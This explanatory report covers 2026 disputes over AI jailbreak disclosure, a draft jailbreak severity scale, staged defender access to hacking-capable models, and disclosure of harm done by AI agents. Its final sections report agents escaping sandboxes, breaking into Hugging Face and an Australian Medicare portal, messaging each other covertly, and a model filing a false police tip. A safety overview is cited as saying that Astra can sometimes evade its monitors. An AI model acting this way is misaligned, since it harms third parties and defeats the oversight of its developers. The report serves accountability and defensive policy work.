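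Moussouris had already seen a similar mistake in export controls. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such controls, added rules on "intrusion software" that were so broad they unintentionally covered vulnerability disclosure and the sharing of information during cyberattacks. Moussouris belonged to the American expert group that spent years winning exemptions for defensive work.

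### The new classifier

Working with the government, Anthropic trained an improved safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

Moussouris was therefore wrong if she meant that nobody could block the behaviour, but she was right that blocking it would hurt defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. It has not said how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The 99% figure covers only the one technique.

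Officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic reported only the general verdict. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards very strong, the shutdown is harder to justify, though CAISI has not publicly explained its view.

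The arrangement with Opus 4.8 also limits what the fix can achieve, because Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 can find every vulnerability in Amazon's report. Someone whose repair request triggers the classifier may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model. The block can make a difference only for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 could find and Opus 4.8 could not, and Amazon's report contained none.

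Anthropic later published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should stop. Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to known defenders |
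| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known vulnerabilities | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Most of what Amazon's researchers got from the model belongs in the last two rows. But the same repair request can also belong in the second row, depending on how obscure the faults in the code are. The user may not know how obscure they are, and the classifier may be unable to detect it, until the model has found them.

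Fable 5 was also inconsistent in refusing to look for faults but agreeing to repair them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (February 2026) addresses this kind of problem by basing refusals on the content of a request, in a way each organisation can adjust to the risk it will accept. Such a rule would probably treat the review and the repair alike, because both require the model to find the same faults. Anthropic would then have had to allow both or block both. Its new classifier moves towards blocking both, which is the choice Moussouris warned against.

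### How far the comparison with Spectre holds

Spectre and Meltdown also came from a feature that customers wanted. Intel said its processors were operating as designed, and Moussouris said much the same about Fable 5. In both cases a complete fix would have made the product worse.

Speculative execution was meant to make processors faster, and letting one program read another's passwords was an unintended side effect. Engineers could therefore try to stop the leak and keep the speed. They succeeded with Meltdown in newer chips, and the protection for older ones slowed programs without changing what those programs could do. With an AI model, however, the useful answer and the harmful one can be identical. A software developer who asks Fable 5 to repair a file needs to know where the fault is, and the same answer could help a thief who has copied the file.

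No change to the model can withhold such an answer from the thief while still giving it to the developer, because the company would have to know who was asking. Anthropic accepts this for its high-risk category, saying that legitimate and harmful work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company then has to check people's identities and restrict access, which chip makers never had to consider for Spectre.

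This objection to the comparison is stronger for some model capabilities than for others. Defenders have little use for working ransomware, so Anthropic can block requests for it without hindering them much. A jailbreak that got ransomware out of Fable 5 would be much like an ordinary security flaw, because Anthropic, its customers and the government would all want it stopped. The comparison is weakest for finding vulnerabilities, where defenders and attackers need the same capability, and somewhat stronger for turning vulnerabilities into attacks.

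When the reported behaviour is intended, a developer also has to establish whether it is dangerous, not just whether it can be reproduced. Anyone who doubted Spectre could run the attack and see whether it leaked a secret. Amazon's result was easy to reproduce, and Anthropic reproduced it on weaker models too, but that did not show whether the behaviour was dangerous. The two sides roughly agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about how much it mattered.

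### The draft severity scale

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted that Anthropic build guardrails that nobody could bypass. This is impossible because no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved this in June 2026, as Resilient Cyber explains. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If every model can be jailbroken somehow, officials need a way to tell which jailbreaks justify drastic action.

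Anthropic and its partners hope to supply one, and Fortune (2026) reported that they also planned a shared playbook for responding. Their early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale or CJS, scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for work at the level of an expert, or work that greatly speeds up an expert, if misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few good answers from many bad ones.
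- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential gets 0.

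The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because the model revealed one exceptionally dangerous vulnerability, because the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or because an attacker could combine it with other unfixed weaknesses. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using against power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

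Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability discovered in widely used logging software in 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored well above zero because it would have given an attacker something new. If a jailbroken model did exactly the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

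If Anthropic's account of Amazon's report is right, the scale would probably have put the reported method at CJS-0 as well. The method was easy to use and soon widely known, but weaker models could already do everything it had made Fable 5 do. An official who thought the method could reach Mythos's full abilities would have rated its capability gain as high and put it at a much higher level. The scale would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have made clear to both sides that they disagreed about capability gain. They could then have tested the method on harder code before anyone withdrew the model, and might have had an answer within days.

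The discoverability score also makes severity depend on how a jailbreak is disclosed. A jailbreak that its finder keeps secret scores lower than the same jailbreak posted on social media. This makes sense as a measure of immediate risk, because fewer people can use a secret method. But a developer that ranks its work by these scores might give a finder who kept quiet lower priority than one who published. Developers could avoid this by also rating how severe a jailbreak would be if it leaked, and using that rating to set the deadline for the fix.

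### Who should grade, and against what

The most common objection is that developers would be grading themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals, but they support the scale and have called on other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity. The newsletter Resilient Cyber doubts that people would trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer to move the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's writer discloses that he is a founding member of that project. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

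The floor rule is a partial reply. It stops a company from calculating a high level and then explaining it away, but it doesn't stop the company from scoring too low to begin with. The temptation to do so is greatest for capability gain, because a zero there ends the assessment and sets the floor at zero. Published axes let other people repeat the scoring if they can see the evidence. Outsiders can also test safeguards, as FAR.AI did for its AI Security Leaderboard.

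Even an outside grader has to be acceptable to everyone involved. Moussouris was well qualified, since she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, but Anthropic had chosen her. According to an Axios report cited by Kahn, an unnamed source suggested that the choice inflamed tensions because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". The companies and the government would have done better to agree on reviewers before a dispute arose.

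CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that the government grade jailbreaks. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Washington think tank, wrote it while Fable 5 was still offline. Under his proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would then assess the severity, share the information within the government and decide what to make public. Depending on the result, the response could range from a simple fix to identity checks to a full shutdown.

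His axes differ somewhat from Anthropic's. Hayum would consider how many subjects a jailbreak covers, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. He would also consider whether it keeps working through a long task in which the model acts as an agent, or only for a single answer. This last test is a useful addition because a jailbreak for single answers can be much easier to develop. The Fable 5 safety document reports that Britain's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to long tasks.

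A government assessment would be more independent of the developer, and officials could test several companies' models without asking each for permission to share the method. But this government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Sacks had publicly accused the company of exploiting fears about AI. Sacks denied that the order was related to the military dispute. To persuade sceptics, though, the government would have to publish its criteria and apply them equally to every developer. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

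Another objection is that the standard of comparison keeps moving. The Frontier Model Forum makes the general point that an advanced ability today may be ordinary defensive practice later. A jailbreak could therefore drop from a high level to zero only because a competitor released a stronger model with weaker safeguards. The world would be no safer, but jailbreaks of every other company's models would look harmless because one company was careless. It is also debatable whether an ability counts as widely available if people can get it only by jailbreaking another company's model, even if doing so is easy.

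Anthropic answers that the scale should measure what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a fault that every scanner detects would not slow attackers down, and it would make the fault harder for defenders to repair. This is a good argument about where a developer should spend its time, but a weaker guide for governments, which also have to care about the total danger when many models can do the same harmful thing. Governments could record both the level when the jailbreak was reported and the current level, so that a fall would be visible and someone would have to explain it. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, the company that buys jailbreaks, would be affected less because it raises the score as a method works on more models and more vendors' products.

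The scale also leaves out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with an AI agent that controls a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in the chatbot and a disaster in the agent. Software security has had this problem for years with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. A score alone does not show whether criminals are exploiting a flaw or whether a particular organisation is exposed to it. The US government's cybersecurity agency recently stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines, in favour of a method that includes such factors. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations would have to add this context to jailbreak scores themselves, and that most would not bother.

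Anthropic described its draft as a starting point and asked for criticism. The Frontier Model Forum then proposed a rating in November. According to Ferreira, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so it shares most of its basic ideas with Anthropic's draft. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum, but they have not made clear whether its rating will replace the draft. Having two similar scales would bring back some of the old confusion, especially if a jailbreak were rated high on one and medium on the other.

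## Giving defenders a head start when the finding is a dangerous capability

A severity scale can help a developer decide how quickly to block a jailbreak. It is less useful when the finding concerns the model's own abilities, because the developer has nothing to patch and usually wants the model to keep them. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The company announced this publicly but did not release the model generally. It gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

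Giving defenders a head start resembles staged patching, except that the developer releases access to the model in stages, and no patch exists at the start. The Spectre insiders received a description of a few related flaws and wrote fixes for everyone else. An organisation with early access to Mythos Preview gets a way of finding flaws, most of them still unknown. Each flaw it finds needs its own report, repair and period of secrecy. One capability finding can therefore lead to thousands of ordinary disclosures, and the value of the head start depends on how many flaws people fix before it ends.

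### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company's Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples that developers had already patched. The first had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was in the video software FmFpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the third, Mythos combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that some of the news was out before the launch because a draft post about Mythos had leaked through a misconfigured publishing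 system.

Partners could use the model through Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic's pages give different but consistent numbers of partners. The launch text names 12 organisations: Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* counts eleven, presumably because it leaves out Anthropic. The launch text also mentions "over 40" organisations that it doesn't name. Eleven and a little over 40 make slightly more than 50, which matches the "roughly 50 initial partners" in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 more,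 for a total of about 200.

The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

### Reporting and fixing the flaws

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Anthropic gives no total for the flaws the partners have fixed, so most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software.

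For those scans, Anthropic passes the model's findings to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this check, including to those who ask for them. It normally publishes the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first.

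Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first public count, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest one in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

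Between those dates, the number of reported flaws rose more than six times as fast as the number of patched ones. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing else. The estimate is rough, because maintainers may decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic removed duplicates from its November count. But the dashboard lists almost 38,000 candidate flaws in all, most of which nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed.

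Checking and repair are the slowest steps, and both depend on people. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies scanning their own code can move faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

A 90-day deadline works less well on a volunteer who has received dozens of reports than on a vendor that is ignoring one. Ninety days from the May count ended on 20 August. Even if every patch in the November count fixed a flaw reported by May, more than 900 of those early reports would have no recorded patch, though Anthropic may since have struck some of them out. Publishing the unpatched flaws on schedule exposes users who have no fix, but if Anthropic waits, the deadline loses its force and someone else may find the flaws.

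Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Garrity also reported that Anthropic's dashboard then listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed only 202.

The ledger is a clever way to keep a finding secret and still prove it later. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. The hash reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but once the description is public, anyone can recompute the code and check that the text hasn't changed. Garrity doubted Anthropic's high rate of valid findings partly because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That inference is weak, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard*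 (2026) explains that editing a description also produces a withdrawn entry. Garrity's other example is harder to dismiss. Mythos reported five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and curl's lead developer confirmed one as a vulnerability.

### Daybreak and GPT-5.6-Cyber

On 10 August, OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual system-level cyber safeguards, for work such as code review and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

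OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the classifiers made little difference because Sol was still trained to refuse these requests. To give defenders this help, OpenAI had to train a different version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which did worse than Sol on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with writing useful reports about them.

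OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. It also found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of an operating system it did not name.

Approved users must prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. Since September, individual accounts have also needed a physical security key. These checks matter more than for an ordinary product, because a criminal who took over a Daybreak Red account would get a model trained to cooperate with most attack requests.

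### The delay of Astra

Three days before that expansion, OpenAI had announced that Astra might be too dangerous to release with its existing protections. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

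- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal

GPT-5.6-Cyber had only reached "High", the level below. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that this is how OpenAI could delay one model and release another that refuses less within the same few days. The framework bases safeguards on a model's abilities and doesn't specify who should have access.

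OpenAI published its warning the day after it reached this conclusion. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, and said it would have government agencies test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

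On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of Daybreak organisations, and paying customers were to get it within days. OpenAI limited access for the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend that access to Daybreak Blue later.

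OpenAI released Astra after the 27-day delay because it judged that stronger safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough, although the model had not become less capable. It had trained Astra to refuse more attacks, made it stricter with accounts it considered risky, and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to try. One of the protections OpenAI relied on had therefore become less dependable, although the company found that Astra broke safety rules less often overall.

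OpenAI deserves credit for warning people before it was certain. But it wrote the threshold, ran the main tests and decided when its own safeguards were good enough. It also used its delay mainly to protect its model from misuse, whereas Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used theirs to look for flaws. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public launch of Fable 5, which put a model of the same class behind classifiers. A week before that launch, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have the safeguards a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

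### Who gets in, and what outsiders lose

In 2017 Google's researchers set the disclosure date, and the chip makers chose most of those who were told in advance. With Mythos and Astra, one company controls both the timing and who gets early access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do this work.

The group given early access was still broader in some respects than the one for Spectre. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, while Linux developers had first heard of Spectre through rumours. Outsiders also knew from the first day that attackers might soon have much better tools, so they could speed up their patching, whereas users of vulnerable processors had no such warning in 2017.

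Outsiders mainly lose time and business. A security company with early access can offer customers a service that a smaller rival can't match. Axios reports in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* that OpenAI lets Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its cyber models into their products. The last three were also among Anthropic's launch partners. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were insiders for both Spectre and Glasswing.

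Small firms can now apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which Anthropic expanded to three tiers in October:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main use | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks to test security | Two weeks, currently longer |
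| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids | No target |

The lowest tier lets an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport use recent Mythos models. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without the industry's usual credentials needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to exclude criminals, but they will also exclude some capable people. A firm also needs separate approval for every service it sells using the model.

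Money is another obstacle. Once their free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. It later created a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

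Foreign governments have had better access than they did with Spectre, but on American terms. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received Mythos access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government, so Washington has a say in whether a German power company gets that access. June's export controls on Mythos 5 showed how suddenly foreigners can lose access. Not all American agencies want access, and the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos in September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

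### The company that announces the danger also sells the model

Chip makers had a commercial reason to play down Spectre, but an AI developer has the opposite incentive, because announcing that its model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without giving details. He also noted how few of the flaws had been patched.

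Some evidence supports his suspicion. Garrity found that, among flaws graded by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may want their software to look safer, but they also know better than Claude which parts of it an attacker can reach.

Still, the danger was more than a marketing claim. Maintainers have confirmed and repaired hundreds of the flaws, and Britain's AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Anthropic also gave up revenue by keeping the model off general sale. The company was justified in withholding details of individual flaws, because those details would have helped attackers while the flaws remained open. That reason doesn't justify withholding totals, such as how many of the partners' 10,000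 serious flaws now have patches.

### When the head start ends

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. Only four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Defenders keep their head start until attackers can get similar abilities from a model without effective safeguards. OpenAI's announcement did not end it, because OpenAI also restricted dangerous uses.

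Open-weight models are the most likely source of an equivalent capability. AISI estimated in July that they were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and early November 2026. By then maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

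Some researchers argued that the head start had barely existed. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reports tests of small, cheap models on vulnerabilities from Anthropic's announcement. Fort works at AISLE, whose own system for finding vulnerabilities competes with Anthropic's. His team gave each model the faulty function and some background. All eight models detected a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time (parameters are the numerical settings a model learns in training) and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model produced a full explanation of it and another a partial one, while a third labelled the code robust.

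The models did worse when AISLE showed them the repaired FreeBSD code. In 18 attempts, six models reported a vulnerability 12 times although it was no longer there. Such errors matter a great deal when searching a large program. Suppose one function in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and a model always catches it but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions. A person would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find the real flaw.

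Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much AISLE had helped the models by choosing which code to show them. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave five public models the entire files containing the same two flaws and asked them to find the vulnerability. In 80 attempts, the models named the correct function as their main finding only three times, and never with a complete explanation. When Semgrep showed them just the FreeBSD function, all three leading commercial models recognised the problem every time.

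Semgrep's test probably underestimates what public models can do, because it used a simple prompt and did not let them run the code. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published in August by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a more realistic attempt. A researcher built software that guided ordinary models, including the open-weight GLM 5.1, through a search for vulnerabilities. The researcher used it to reproduce Anthropic's published findings and to discover new vulnerabilities in widely used software. The new discoveries are stronger evidence than the reproductions, because nobody could have told the models where to look.

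AISLE's result therefore doesn't show that a small model could have done what Mythos did. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show that open models can find this flaw and build an attack without help. In the FreeBSD case, the attack was too large for the available space, so Mythos delivered it in 15 parts. The small models suggested other approaches, but AISLE did not test whether they worked.

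The result shows that Anthropic could not preserve much of the head start once a flaw's location was known. An attacker who sees a patch, or hears which function is faulty, can use a cheap public model to understand the problem. Restricting Mythos protects users from flaws still hidden in millions of lines of code, but it does little for those who haven't yet installed a published fix.

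## Disclosing harm done by a developer's own AI agents

Developers restricted their most capable hacking models to keep outsiders from misusing them, but in 2026 some of the harm came from the companies' own training and testing. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic then had to decide whom to tell and how soon.

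With Spectre, an outsider's deadline pushed the chip makers to act. When a company's own AI agent breaks into a website, the company usually holds the best evidence and may be the only one that knows about the break-in. It also has the most to lose from publicity. The injured party may never have used the company's products.

As with Spectre, an unrepaired hole can justify delaying public disclosure of an agent's break-in. The developer should still warn the victim, who may be the only one able to close the hole. Attackers learn very little from a private warning, so the developer needs to delay it only until it knows roughly what happened and whom to contact.

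### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could hack. It had switched off their usual cyber safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's technical report says that agents got out on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to their test.

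Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on an internal server. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced some of them. That day they also told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July and later updated its preliminary findings.

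OpenAI's staff acted quickly once they understood what had happened, but they had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI repaired the server and reported a flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

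OpenAI handled JFrog's flaw through ordinary coordinated disclosure, while the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise how serious the agents' behaviour was. The company now acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond faster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

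In a comment published with the first account, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI had by then given Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders, and the two companies were still investigating together. However, CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

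### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its older training and testing records for other victims. One was Services Australia, which runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

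Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, but waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

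OpenAI was now in much the same position as someone who finds a jailbreak, writes to a general address and hopes that the right team reads it. It also described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff first handled it as one, checking that the vulnerability was real before they escalated the case. OpenAI did explain in the email that a model had already exploited the vulnerability, but it could reasonably have telephoned to report a break-in at a government agency.

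Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed contacting those affected because it first wanted a clearer picture of events, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He conceded that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to warn people with partial information.

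Even after the extra month, the warning email was inaccurate. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but the company's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

The delay also left the portal exposed for 83 days. Services Australia couldn't fix a flaw it didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

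Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, revealed the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) covers his complaint about the delay. Jo Briskey, who chairs the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese then softened his tone, saying that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

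The Australian government also wanted some secrecy, because its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Thirteen days passed between the email and Albanese's speech, and part of that time was spent confirming and repairing the security hole. A short embargo like this is much easier to defend than the 29 days OpenAI knew about the breach before the agency did.

### Anthropic's reports and the false police tip

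Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a partner had built. A configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts.

That search missed a fourth incident, a break-in in January. Anthropic's staff found it in August, about seven months later, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company has notified all the affected parties. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

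On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

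The Philadelphia Police Department, one of the affected bodies, made its own case public. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip through the department's website about unsolved murders. A filter treated the tip as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

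*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic learned of the tip more than two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and said such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

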